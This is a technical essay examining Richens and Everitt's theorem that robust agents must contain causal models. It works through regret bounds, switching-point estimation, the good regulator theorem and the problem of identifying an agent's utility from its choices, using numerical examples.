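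The agent doesn't have to observe Z. Richens and Everitt stress that the variables that undergo the shifts must be causally sufficient, but the variables the agent sees need not be. They add that a causally sufficient list always exists, relying on Hans Reichenbach's principle that all statistical associations are due to underlying causal structures. The principle may be true, but an investigator can't use it to work out which variables to put on the list.

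The list of variables also determines which shifts count as local. Richens and Everitt give moving an object in an image as an example of a local intervention. This is correct if the object's position is a variable, because the move adds a fixed amount to it. If the variables are pixels, the move is not local, because each pixel's new value depends on the value a neighbouring pixel had before. Using pixels also makes the class of local interventions enormous. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 binary variables, and the number of joint local interventions on them has 473 digits.

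The LessWrong summary objects that an agent's own model of the world should not depend on someone else's choice of variables. In its example, an investigator questions a person or a language model about health. One list includes sodium intake, blood pressure and arterial stiffness. Another consists of dietary habits, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy. The same agent would yield a different causal graph for each list. The post concludes that the procedure reveals what the agent implicitly believes about causal relations among the investigator's variables, and that calling the result the agent's world model is misleading.

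Interventions on broad variables such as dietary habits can also be ambiguous. A diet can become worse through more salt or more sugar, and these may affect the heart differently, so "force dietary habits to be poor" has no single effect until the investigator specifies how the diet changes. Without that, there may be no best decision for the agent to find under the shift, and regret is undefined.

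## Knowing which shift has occurred

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift it faces. Richens and Everitt make this explicit in a corollary of Theorem 2 by writing the policy as π(d | pa_D, σ), so the agent's decision depends on the shift σ as well as on what it observes. If this policy has regret of at most δ under every shift in the class, it contains the same information as an approximate causal model.

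This setting is meant to show what an agent needs to adapt without retraining, when it knows only the original environment and a description of the change. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions about the weather from one station's measurements. The system learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If its score depends on the real weather, it should stop copying the gauge and instead base its answers about wind on how often it is windy, or on the temperature and rainfall. It can do this only if it already knows how wind relates to the other measurements.

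In practice, an agent may have to discover for itself that a gauge has jammed.

### Whether a known shift is the easier case

Richens and Everitt argue that adapting to known shifts is "strictly easier" than adapting to unknown ones, so the harder task requires at least as much knowledge as the easier one. An agent that has low regret under every shift without knowing which one has occurred can do just as well when told the shift, by ignoring that information. It then has low regret under known shifts, so Theorem 2 applies.

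This is logically valid, but an agent with no information about the shift cannot have low regret under every possible shift, because it has to use the same policy for all of them. In the guessing task, that policy is a single probability g of guessing 0. Its regret is 1 − g under do(Y=0) and g under do(Y=1), so at least one of these is 0.5 or more.

The same problem arises in every task that the theorem covers. Mixtures of local interventions can produce any distribution over the chance variables, and domain dependence guarantees that two of these distributions have no optimal policy in common. Any fixed policy, including one that responds to observations, therefore has some regret under at least one of the two. The larger of its two regrets has a positive lower bound that holds for all fixed policies, so no fixed policy satisfies the premise when δ is below that bound.

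An agent that copes with hidden shifts must therefore get evidence about them, for example from earlier rounds in the new environment. Richens and Everitt allow for this, and their Theorem 2 still applies to an agent that infers the shift and acts on its inference, as long as the resulting policies have low regret.

The agent doesn't have to infer the shift correctly. In the guessing task, negating X leaves the joint distribution of X and Y unchanged, so no amount of data could reveal the shift, but the best guess also stays the same. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe two ways of altering a fair coin so that it comes up heads three-quarters of the time. One turns half of the tails into heads. The other turns all the tails into heads and half of the original heads into tails. Someone betting on the coin needs to know only the new odds, which are the same either way.

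A little evidence can help a lot if the agent already has a causal model. Suppose it knows that someone has forced X to a value, but considers 0 and 1 equally likely. Without evidence, it gives Y=0 a probability of 0.4 and guesses 1, so its regret under do(X=0) is 0.4. Now suppose it sees Y from one earlier round. If Y was 0, the probability of do(X=0) rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875, and the agent guesses 0. If Y was 1, it guesses 1. Its average regret under do(X=0) falls to 0.12, while its regret under do(X=1) rises from zero to 0.08. With more rounds, both regrets approach zero.

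Ceriscioli and Mohan extend this kind of calculation to planning over many steps. Their planner assigns a probability to every combination of environment state and shift, and updates these probabilities after each action and observation. They prove that the best achievable expected reward remains a piecewise linear and convex function of these probabilities, a property many planning algorithms rely on. The planner needs a causal model from the start because it must work out what it would observe under each possible shift.

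Other agents can use evidence without first having a causal model, which leaves a gap in the argument about easier and harder cases. An agent's task can become harder if a description of the shift replaces its data, though not if the description is added to the data. Suppose an agent adapts by counting how often each guess wins. After do(X=0), it can start counting again. If it could not count and received only the message "X is now 0", it would not know what to guess. So an agent that receives only a description may need prior knowledge that an agent with fresh data does not.

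### Stored knowledge and new data

Consider three agents facing do(X=0), under which Y=0 has a probability of 0.7.

The informed agent receives only a description of the shift. The description doesn't include the 0.7 probability of Y=0 under do(X=0), so the agent has to supply it. In a second environment, this probability might be 0.6. If a shift applies do(X=0) with probability 0.75 and do(Y=1) otherwise, Y=0 has probability 0.525 in the original environment and 0.45 in the second, so the best guess for Y is 0 in the original and 1 in the second. The description is the same in both environments, so an agent that guesses correctly in the original must differ internally from one that guesses correctly in the second.

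The sampling agent receives examples from the shifted environment. If the examples include Y, it can estimate the probability of Y=0 by counting the zeros, without knowing anything about X. If they include only X, it learns that X is now always 0, but not how this affects Y. Even with unlimited data from the original environment, it could not tell whether the probability of Y=0 is now 0.7 (if X causes Y) or 0.4 (if Y causes X).

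Machine-learning researchers call this second situation unsupervised domain adaptation. Richens and Everitt use a similar example to show that it hides a causal discovery problem. If an algorithm can find good policies for all the shifted environments, the causal model must be identifiable from the combined data from the original environment and all the shifted ones. Examples of X alone can be enough in principle, because a known shift in Y changes the distribution of X only if Y causes X. If the examples include Y, the requirement is easy to meet, because the data from do(X=0) and do(X=1) already contain the 0.7 and the 0.1.

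The trial-and-error agent receives no examples. It makes guesses, records the average score for each, and settles on the better one. After every shift, it erases both averages and starts again. It needs no information about X and stores only two averages, yet the investigator can recover the whole causal model from it. For example, when the investigator mixes do(X=0) with do(Y=1), the agent settles on 1 if q is below 5/7 and on 0 if q is above it, because those guesses score best.

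This agent needs a lot of data near the switching point. If the expected scores differ by 0.1, it takes about 270 rounds to pick the better guess 95% of the time. If they differ by 0.01, it takes about 27,000. The regret bound applies only to the policy the agent settles on, so the points it loses while experimenting don't count.

The two doctors in the 2024 paper differ in the same way. The doctor on the new ward cannot experiment and must rely on stored knowledge. Richens and Everitt suggest that the doctor who prescribes pain relief could adapt by trial and error, giving the drug at random and observing how patients' symptoms change. This doctor's eventual decisions would show whether one disease causes the other, even if the doctor had never heard of either. The claim that a robust doctor "must know" the causal relations is justified only for the doctor on the new ward.

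Causal knowledge can still make retraining faster. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2021) compared two models of a cause and an effect, one with the arrow in the right direction and one with it reversed. Both fitted the original data perfectly and then learned from samples of a shifted environment. Earlier researchers had conjectured that the correct model would adapt faster, because an intervention changes only one of its probability tables.

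The conjecture holds when the intervention is on the cause. If each variable has K values, the squared distance between old and new parameters is at least K times as large for the reversed model as for the correct one, and this distance largely determines how quickly a model adapts. When the intervention is on the effect, the reversed model sometimes adapts faster, as it did in simulations with 20 values per variable and probability tables drawn uniformly at random. In all these cases, either model can eventually fit the new environment, so with retraining, getting the causal direction wrong may slow adaptation without preventing good performance.

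Language models that adapt to examples in their prompts combine stored knowledge with new data, and a later section discusses them.

### What it means to have learned a causal model

Richens and Everitt state the conclusion of their corollary in terms of informational equivalence. They define a policy as informationally equivalent to a causal model if anyone with the policy can answer every question about correlations and interventions that someone with the model could answer.

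The trial-and-error agent gets much of that information from the environment, whereas the informed agent must have it before the shift occurs. The information need not be in any particular form. In the guessing task, the informed agent could store the probability of Y=0 under each of the 16 joint interventions in the previous section's table. Given any mixture, it would average these numbers in the stated proportions and guess 0 if the result was above one half. It would never have any regret, yet it would store no graph and no separate figure for how often X is 0, though that figure could be calculated from the table. A programmer could also have typed in the 16 numbers, so the agent need not have learned them in the ordinary sense.

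This table is arguably a causal model of a sort, since it lists the effects of interventions on Y. But it doesn't have separate parts for separate causal relations, and the agent doesn't reason from causes to effects when it uses the table.

Such tables quickly become impractical. In the previous section's example with 20 variables, the table would need about 1.1 trillion entries, while a causal model would need at most 160 numbers. This is a good reason to expect a robust agent with limited memory to store something more compact, perhaps a causal model. However, the theorem does not assume limited memory, and there may be other compact ways to store the same information.

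Finding out what an agent represents internally requires a different kind of evidence. Richens and Everitt cite Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), who trained a language model to predict legal moves in Othello and found that it represented the state of the board internally. When the researchers altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside its training distribution. This shows that the model uses the representation, which its predictions alone could not have established.

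Accurate prediction is weak evidence for an explicit causal graph. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) pools 1,240 trained models of multi-agent environments. Models that yielded better causal graphs also made better predictions, but this was because stronger interventions in the training data improved both. The association disappeared after controlling for intervention strength, and a model without a graph predicted as well as one with a graph given the same data.

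It also matters whether the recovered causal model describes the environment or the agent's beliefs about it. Friedl and colleagues use a separate causal model for each. *General agents contain world models* draws a similar contrast with Leonard Savage's work in decision theory, which fits beliefs and a utility function to an agent's choices without establishing that the beliefs are true. The 2025 theorem recovers the environment's real dynamics because it assumes the agent succeeds in the real environment. If the agent did well only by the standards of its own model, the method would recover something like that model instead. With the trial-and-error agent, the investigator recovers true facts about X even though the agent has no beliefs about X.

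Richens and Everitt write that an interpretable causal model can always be extracted from a sufficiently capable and robust controller, and they leave efficient methods to future work. The effort required depends on the number of switching points and on how the agent adapts. The investigator can ask an informed agent about hypothetical shifts by describing them. With a trial-and-error agent, the investigator has to make each change in the real environment and wait for the agent to retrain. Anyone able to make these changes could usually measure their effects directly, unless the variables are hidden, as the diseases are in the pain-relief example.

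### The good regulator theorem

The good regulator theorem is subject to the same confusion between good behaviour and an internal model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that good regulation requires making a model, because a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must share the structure of the system it controls.

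*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* illustrates the setup with a thermostat. The outside temperature fluctuates at random, the thermostat measures it and responds, and the room temperature depends on both. In the theorem, the best regulator minimises the entropy of the outcome, making it as predictable as possible. It may choose at random between responses to the same state only if they all lead to the same outcome. Removing this unnecessary randomness leaves exactly one response to each state, so the response is a function of the state, which is the limited conclusion mentioned in the first section.

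An agent that sees Y in the guessing task and copies it meets this standard. It has one response to each value of Y and never makes a mistake, but it needs no information about how often Y is 0 or what causes Y.

John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper had "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He argued that their claim is false if making a model has its usual meaning of working out a system's variables, parameters or structure from information about them.

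Wentworth repaired the theorem in two steps. First, he gave the regulator incomplete information about the system. The simplest optimal regulator then responds only to the probabilities that this information implies for the system's possible states. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* discusses this version and also allows the outcome to be partly random for a given state and response. Second, Wentworth had the regulator store its information in memory before learning which of many tasks it would face. If the tasks are varied enough, the memory must preserve all of those probabilities, because any of them could matter for some task.

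Richens and Everitt describe their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. Like Wentworth's repair of that theorem, it relies on variety, but in the environment rather than the task. Wentworth's regulator has to store its information before it learns the task, so his theorem constrains what its memory contains. Richens and Everitt don't impose this requirement, but the informed agent meets a similar one because it has to choose using knowledge it had before it received the description of the shift. The trial-and-error agent doesn't, because it can wait for the shift and then collect the data it needs.

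## Low regret in every shifted environment

Theorem 2 allows the agent a regret of up to δ under every shift, but the recovered causal model then contains errors. The bound has to be fairly tight to be meaningful, because even a random policy satisfies a loose enough one. Richens and Everitt rescale the utility function to run from 0 to 1 and count δ as small if it is much less than 1.

### How far the switching point can move

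When the investigator mixes a shift σ with the known intervention σ′, an agent with zero regret switches from d₂ to d₃ at the proportion q_crit. At any proportion q, the expected score of d₂ minus that of d₃ is

Δ × (1 − q/q_crit)

where Δ is, as before, the difference between the two scores under σ′. An agent with a regret bound of δ can choose wrongly only where this quantity lies between −δ and δ. Its actual switching point, q̃, therefore satisfies

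q_crit × (1 − δ/Δ) ≤ q̃ ≤ q_crit × (1 + δ/Δ)

This is the main step in Lemma 5 of the 2024 paper. In the guessing task, Δ is 1, so with δ = 0.1 the agent can switch up to 10% early or late. For do(X=0), the exact switch is at 5/7, or about 0.714, so the agent can switch anywhere from 0.643 to 0.786. The investigator puts the observed switch into the usual formula as if it were exact. A switch at 0.643 gives an estimate of 0.78 for P(Y=0 | X=0), and a switch at 0.786 gives 0.64.

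| Probability | True value | Exact switch | Possible switches at δ = 0.1 | Possible estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(Y=0 given X=0) | 0.7 | 0.714 | 0.643 to 0.786 | 0.64 to 0.78 |
| P(Y=0 given X=1) | 0.1 | 0.556 | 0.500 to 0.611 | 0 to 0.18 |
| P(X=0) | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.750 to 0.917 | 0.25 to 0.71 |

The estimates for Y still differ enough to show that X affects Y. The estimate for X is much worse, for reasons explained below.

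Lemma 6 gives the general size of the error. For small δ, the estimate of Q, the score difference under σ, is off by at most about

δ × (1 + |Q|/Δ)

For do(X=0), this is 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14, which gives an error of 0.07 in the probability. (One line in the paper's proof of Lemma 5 has Δ where Q should be, but the lemma is correct.) The investigator can reduce the error by choosing a σ′ with a large Δ, but cannot bring it below δ. If Δ is no larger than δ, the agent may choose d₃ even under σ′, and the investigator may learn nothing from the mixture.

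The agent could switch back and forth many times as q goes from 0.643 to 0.786 without breaking the regret bound. This does no extra harm, because the algorithm samples random values of q and counts how often the agent chooses d₂. The agent always chooses d₂ below this range and never above it, so the count gives a result within the same limits.

Agents that choose at random are harder to handle. If an agent guesses wrongly 10% of the time, whatever the shift, its regret in the guessing task is never more than 0.1. But the algorithm counts a draw of q only if every decision the agent might make is best under σ′, so it would count none.

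The investigator can solve this by recording only the agent's more frequent decision. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves results for agents that randomise, starting from the fact that regret in a choice between two actions is the probability of the wrong action times the gap between their scores. (The paper also divides by the best achievable score.) The more frequent decision can be wrong only when the agent errs at least half the time. If regret is at most δ, the gap must then be at most 2δ, so the range of possible switching points at most doubles.

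### What "linear in δ" leaves out

For small δ, the errors in Theorem 2 grow linearly, but the theorem does not limit how steep the line is.

To turn a score difference into a probability, the investigator divides by β(c′) − β(c″), which measures how much the variable's value changes the score difference between the two decisions. This divisor is 1 − (−1) = 2 for Y and 0.4 − (−0.8) = 1.2 for X. If X affected Y only weakly, with P(Y=0 | X) equal to 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.7 and 0.1, the divisor for X would be 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2. The table shows the approximate error in each case, assuming for X that the investigator already knows P(Y | X) exactly.

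| Estimated probability | Divisor | Error at δ = 0.1 | Error at δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(Y=0 given X=0) | 2 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| P(X=0) | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| P(X=0), if X had a weak effect on Y | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

An error of 0.5 around a true value of 0.5 means that the investigator learns nothing. This happens because, with the weak effect, the expected scores of the two guesses differ by at most 0.1 however common X=0 is, so an agent with δ = 0.1 may guess either way.

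This also limits what the agent's choices reveal about other tasks, such as guessing X. In the environment with the weak effect, an agent could keep its regret below 0.1 when guessing Y without knowing how common X=0 is. The model recovered from its choices would then be useless for guessing X.

The errors also accumulate, because the investigator calculates β from estimated tables. The estimate of P(X=0) in the original task would lie between 0.39 and 0.59 if the table for Y were exact, but the worst combination of errors in that table widens the range to the 0.25 to 0.71 shown earlier.

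Variables farther from Y are harder to estimate precisely. In a chain of binary variables leading to Y, each extra link multiplies the divisor by that link's strength. If every link changes the next variable's probability by 0.6, as the link from X to Y does, the divisor for a variable ten links away from Y is 2 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.012. To estimate that variable's probability to within 0.05, the investigator would need an agent with a regret bound of at most about 0.0006, even if all the tables in between were exact.

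For any one environment covered by the theorem, the errors shrink to zero as δ does. But no single value of δ is small enough for every environment, because the divisor can be arbitrarily close to zero. The phrase "almost all" excludes only environments where the divisor is exactly zero.

### Missing arrows and false ones

The investigator must decide whether a difference between two estimates reflects a real causal effect or only the agent's regret. Richens and Everitt's method uses each observed switch and the regret bound δ to calculate the range in which the true probability must lie. The investigator draws an arrow only if two of these ranges do not overlap.

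At δ = 0.1, the range for P(Y=0 | X=0) never goes below 0.57 and the range for P(Y=0 | X=1) never goes above 0.26, so the investigator always finds the arrow from X to Y. The arrow is certain to be found for any δ below about 0.23. With the weak effect (0.55 and 0.45), δ must be below about 0.048 to guarantee this.

The recovered graph contains no false arrows if δ is an upper bound on the agent's regret. Suppose X has no effect on Y, so P(Y=0) is 0.4 whatever the value of X. An agent with regret of up to 0.1 might switch late under do(X=0) and early under do(X=1), giving estimates of 0.45 and 0.33 for P(Y=0). An investigator who believed the agent's regret was at most 0.01 would take the difference as real and draw a false arrow from X to Y.

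The investigator can't get a trustworthy value of δ from the agent's choices, because a consistent agent with false beliefs about the environment looks the same as one with true beliefs. Measuring regret directly requires knowing the best achievable score under each shift, which depends on the causal model the investigator is trying to recover.

### The simulated environments

Richens and Everitt tested how regret affects the recovered model in 1,000 simulated environments, each with two hidden binary variables, X and Y, and a choice between two decisions. They randomly chose the direction of the arrow between X and Y, the joint probabilities and the utility function. To simulate imperfect agents, they calculated the best decision for each query, and whenever the other decision was also within the regret bound, they picked between the two at random.

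Richens and Everitt express the regret bound as a percentage of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. With a bound of 30%, the procedure found the correct arrow in about 90% of environments. Errors appeared to grow less than proportionally with the regret bound. They conclude that causal structure can be identified much more accurately than chance, even from agents that generalise weakly.

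A 30% bound is stricter than "weakly" suggests. In the guessing task, the two guesses differ by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 before any shift, so the bound means δ = 0.06. The agent must still guess correctly under all 16 joint interventions, because the guesses differ by at least 0.2 under each one. It can make mistakes only in mixtures where the guesses are almost equally good.

The test was easy in two other ways. It had only two possible graphs, so a random guess would be right half the time. Both variables also affected utility directly, which avoided the small divisors that come with long chains.

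The simulated agents' mistakes were also unusually harmless. If the agent makes a new random choice for each query, as the description suggests, its early and late switches cancel out. In the guessing task with δ = 0.1, such an agent would choose 1 in all draws of q below 0.643 and in half of those between 0.643 and 0.786. That comes to 71.4% of draws, the same share as for an agent with zero regret. The cancellation fails only when the range of possible switches extends past q = 1. The simulation had no agents with false beliefs. An agent of that kind would switch late every time, and more queries would not remove the error.

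In a few runs, sampling errors produced impossible probabilities, and Richens and Everitt replaced the results with random guesses. Their published pseudocode chooses between the graphs by checking whether two estimated probabilities are equal. Estimates from random samples are almost never exactly equal, so the program they ran presumably used a different rule.

### The largest regret and the average

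Theorem 2 assumes a limit on the agent's regret under each shift separately. Tests of AI systems more often report an average, which is a much weaker guarantee. If an agent faces 1,000 equally likely shifts and has an average regret of 0.001, it could have zero regret under 999 of them and fail completely under the other one.

Markov's inequality states how much an average does guarantee. Since regret is never negative, an average of μ means that

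share of shifts with regret of at least t ≤ μ/t

If regret averages 0.001 across shifts, at most 1% of shifts can have a regret of 0.1 or more. The average guarantees a regret of at most δ in each of m equally likely shifts only if it is no more than δ/m.

In the guessing task, an agent can have a low average regret and still be wrong about the direction of causation. The agent from the first section, which believes Y causes X, guesses correctly under 14 of the 16 joint interventions. It fails only when X is forced to 0 and Y is left alone or negated, with a regret of 0.4 in both cases. Its average regret over all 16 is 0.05.

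The gap grows with the number of variables. With 20 binary variables, the proof uses at most about one in 100,000 of the joint interventions. An agent could fail completely under all of those and still have an average regret of at most 0.00001.

Random testing has the same limitation. If an agent passed every one of 3,000 randomly chosen shifts, a tester could be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 0.1% of shifts. Those failures could still include every shift that reveals the causal structure.

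A bound on the largest regret is stricter than the proof needs. The proof never negates binary variables, so an agent could make the worst possible choice under every shift involving a negation and still reveal the correct model through its other choices.

Low average regret can also be enough to recover a probability if the average covers the right mixtures of interventions. Suppose the investigator mixes do(X=0) with do(Y=1) at proportions spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent's average regret over these mixtures is 0.001. Switching decisions too late by η adds regret that grows with η², so the agent can switch at most about 0.038 too late or too early. If the true probability is 0.7, the estimate then lies between 0.66 and 0.74.

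Nayebi proves a general result of this kind. The agent bets either that some event will happen or on a lottery with a known chance of winning. The investigator repeats this with K lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced, and estimates the event's probability from how often the agent bets on it. If the average regret is μ, the average squared error of these estimates is at most

2μ + 1/(4K²)

With μ = 0.001 and 100 lotteries, the typical error is at most about 0.045. The bound is useless for a single lottery at even odds because, as in the guessing task, a single choice reveals only which outcome is more likely.

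The result covers many events, so the error is an average too. Nayebi's similar theorem about goals instead of shifts also replaces a limit on the largest regret with one on the average, and it too bounds only the recovered model's average error. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a model has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, each giving the chance that an action in one state leads to another. An average error of 0.01 would allow 20 of them to be completely wrong.

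*General agents contain world models* describes an experiment in an environment of this size. The researchers trained agents on records of random actions, with longer records producing more capable agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the paper's theorem guaranteed nothing about the model recovered from it. But the recovered models had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve goals with n steps. This is good evidence that a few total failures need not make the rest of a recovered model inaccurate, although the experiment varied the agents' goals and not their environment.

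Even when its largest regret is bounded, an agent may not know about rare events. Under the theorem in the same paper, if an agent's success rate is within 4% of the best possible for every goal of up to 50 steps, the recovered value for a transition with a probability of 0.01 may be off by 0.02, so the agent might not know that the transition is possible.

If goals can be arbitrarily long, a uniform bound may be unattainable. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that always choose the same action for a given state and goal. They prove that, for any permitted failure rate below 100%, a suboptimal agent of this kind exceeds that rate on some goal. Small shortfalls can compound over many steps. If an agent's chance of success at some step is 99% of the best possible, and a goal requires that step 500 times, its chance of achieving the goal is less than 1%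 of the best possible.

This doesn't carry over to the 2024 theorem, where the agent makes only one decision and its mistakes cannot compound. By Theorem 3, an agent with a sufficiently accurate causal model can keep its regret low under every shift. But Lu and colleagues also point out that one weak spot can determine a worst-case guarantee even if it doesn't affect most of what the agent does, and this does apply to the 2024 theorem.

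They therefore test one transition at a time. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, goals of up to 50 steps and a failure rate of 4%, their error bound is about 0.02, compared with about 0.10 from the 2025 theorem. However, their algorithm checks the agent against the true transition probability, so the tester must already know that probability.

### What training rewards

Standard training methods reduce the average loss over the training data, so they control the average regret rather than the largest. If a shift occurs in one of every 1,000 training environments, it can add at most 0.001 to the average, however badly the agent handles it.

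Richens and Everitt suggest that agents trained to maximise reward across many environments have an incentive to learn a causal model, because they cannot generalise without one. The strength of this incentive depends on how common the relevant shifts are. If all 16 joint interventions were equally common, the agent that has the arrow backwards would raise its average score by 0.05 by learning the right direction. If the two interventions it gets wrong made up only one round in 1,000, the gain would be 0.0004, which could easily be too small to matter next to other ways of improving. They add that even a strong incentive is not enough if the training data lack the information needed to identify the causal model.

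A developer could instead train the agent to do as well as possible in its worst environment. This would match the premise of Theorem 2 more closely, but only for the environments included in training.

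## A known and unchanging utility function

Regret is a shortfall in utility, so a regret bound means nothing until someone specifies the utility function. Friedl and colleagues note that the 2024 theorems treat this function as "given and fixed". That phrase covers three separate assumptions:

- the investigator knows the utility function
- the function is the same under every shift
- the agent's choices are optimal, or nearly so, for this function and not for some other one.

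### Where the proof uses each assumption

The investigator uses the utility function to choose the fully forced states, calculate Δ, turn score differences into probabilities, and decide which variables to study first. Because the function is known, Richens and Everitt treat its input variables as known.

The utility function has to stay the same because the switching formula combines scores from two different shifts. If the payoffs differed between the two shifts, Δ would no longer reliably measure the unknown difference.

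Finally, the agent must optimise this function, because otherwise it would have no reason to switch where the two expected scores are equal.

### A guessing task with an unknown prize

The first assumption turns out to be weaker than it looks. Suppose a correct guess of 1 still scores 1 and a wrong guess scores nothing, but a correct guess of 0 scores w. The agent knows w and the investigator doesn't. If Y=0 has probability p, guessing 0 has an expected score of wp and guessing 1 has an expected score of 1 − p. The agent therefore guesses 0 when

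p > 1/(1 + w)

When the investigator mixes do(X=0) with do(Y=1), the probability of Y=0 is 0.7q, so the agent switches at q = 1/(0.7 × (1 + w)). An investigator who wrongly assumed that w is 1 would calculate the wrong probability of Y=0 under do(X=0), and if w were large enough, the result would be above 1.

The solution is to mix do(Y=0) with do(Y=1). The stated proportions completely determine how likely Y=0 is, so the agent's knowledge of the environment plays no part. The agent switches when do(Y=0) has weight t = 1/(1 + w), which reveals w. The investigator can then calculate

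P(Y=0 | X=0) = t/q

because the agent switches at the same probability of Y=0 in both mixtures. That probability is t in one and P(Y=0 | X=0) × q in the other.

| True w | Switch between do(Y=1) and do(Y=0), t | Switch between do(Y=1) and do(X=0), q | Estimate if the investigator assumes w = 1 | Estimate from t/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.952 | 0.525 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
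| 1.2 | 0.455 | 0.649 | 0.77 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.357 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

This method depends on interventions on Y. Suppose w is 1 and the investigator can intervene only on X. If X is 0 with probability s, then Y=0 has probability 0.1 + 0.6s. The agent guesses 0 when this exceeds 0.5, so it switches at s = 2/3. Now take a second environment in which P(Y=0 | X=0) is 0.35, P(Y=0 | X=1) is 0.05, and w is 3. The agent now guesses 0 when 0.05 + 0.3s exceeds 0.25, so it also switches at s = 2/3. Interventions on X can only change how often X is 0, so they cannot distinguish the two environments.

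The investigator could still learn from a switch that X affects Y, and could learn how common X=0 normally is by mixing the unshifted environment with do(X=0). But the investigator couldn't distinguish a weak effect with a large prize from a stronger effect with a smaller prize.

### More variables and more options

The method extends to any number of variables. Let g(c) be the advantage of one decision over another when the environment is in state c. The investigator forces a state c⁺ where the advantage is positive with probability t, and a state c⁻ where it is negative otherwise. At the switching point,

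g(c⁺) / |g(c⁻)| = (1 − t)/t

Repeating this for other pairs of states gives the advantage in every state, up to a common scale. With two decisions and N binary variables, this takes 2^N − 1 switching points, or about a million for 20 variables. The rest of the procedure may need about 10.5 million, so this adds fairly little. The results also show which variables the choice depends on, so the investigator doesn't need to know them beforehand.

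Two features of the utility function still cannot be determined from the agent's decisions. One is the common scale, since doubling every score changes no decision. The other is any bonus that the agent receives whatever it decides, such as an extra point whenever X is 0. Neither is needed to find the probabilities. The formula for the probability tables divides one score difference by another, so the bonus cancels in the subtraction and the scale cancels in the division.

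With more than two options, more of the utility function may stay hidden. Suppose the agent can again pass for a score of 0.65, and every correct guess scores 1. As the probability of Y=0 rises, the agent switches from guessing 1 to passing at 0.35, and from passing to guessing 0 at 0.65. It would behave the same way if guessing 0 scored 1.35 when right and −0.65 when wrong. The investigator can't tell these two utility functions apart, because guessing 0 and guessing 1 are never the agent's two best options.

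The investigator can still recover the probabilities. When the investigator mixes do(X=0) with do(Y=1), the agent stops guessing 1 at q = 0.5. The investigator already knows from the forced mixtures that the agent does this when Y=0 has probability 0.35, so P(Y=0 | X=0) is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. In general, each switch involves only two decisions, and the investigator only needs to know how their scores compare.

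For an agent with zero regret, the full shift class makes prior knowledge of the utility function almost redundant. That knowledge matters more when the agent is imperfect. If w is really 1 and the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, the investigator may estimate w as anything from 0.82 to 1.22. The possible estimates of P(Y=0 | X=0) then run from 0.57 to 0.86, compared with 0.64 to 0.78 when w is known. The regret bound is also hard to interpret without knowing the range of scores, because a bound of 0.1 is strict if scores run from 0 to 100 and useless if they run from 0 to 0.1.

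### Why economists find this harder

Economists have long inferred people's beliefs from their bets, and they face the same problem of unknown payoffs. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives the example of a woman who privately thinks her husband has a 10% chance of recovering from an illness. Money may be worth more or less to her if he recovers than if he doesn't.

Suppose she thinks he has a 10% chance of recovery, and a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he recovers. She values a dollar paid only if he recovers at 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and a dollar paid only if he doesn't at 0.9. An observer who assumed that money was always worth the same to her would infer that she put his chance of recovery at 25%.

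An earlier version of the paper, *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), includes the general result that any probability strictly between 0 and 1 is consistent with the same bets if one adjusts the utility of money in each state to compensate. This is true even if the bets fit a utility function that doesn't depend on the state, so a good fit doesn't show that such a function is correct. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) describes the problem as "still open".

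The investigator in the causal theorem has an advantage over the economist, who can offer bets on the husband's recovery but can't decide whether he recovers. The investigator can force Y to either value with known odds, which is like making the recovery itself depend on a lottery. Halpern and Piermont have a similar advantage when they derive a utility function from preferences between interventions.

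Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, supports the same conclusion while usually making the opposite assumption, that the workings of the environment are known and the rewards are not. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), distinguish two reasons why the rewards may be impossible to determine. Representational unidentifiability arises when two reward functions are practically equivalent, for example because one is double the other. It is unavoidable, but they consider it superficial. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the observed behaviour fits meaningfully different reward functions, and an experimenter can eliminate it by choosing the right environments.

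In the guessing task, the investigator cannot identify w experimentally by intervening only on X, but can by also intervening on Y. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also resolves the ambiguity by using several tasks, whereas most earlier work relied on observing the agent in a single fixed environment.

### Payoffs that change with the shift

The theorem still holds when the utility function depends on the state of the environment. For instance, the prize w is available only when Y is 0. But if the payoffs depend on which shift has occurred, the investigator may recover a false causal model from a perfect agent.

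Suppose Y causes X, as in the reversed network from the first section. Forcing X then leaves the probability of Y=0 at 0.4. Correct guesses score 1 as usual, except when someone forces X and leaves Y alone. In that case, a correct guess of 0 scores 2.5 after do(X=0), and a correct guess of 1 scores 2 after do(X=1).

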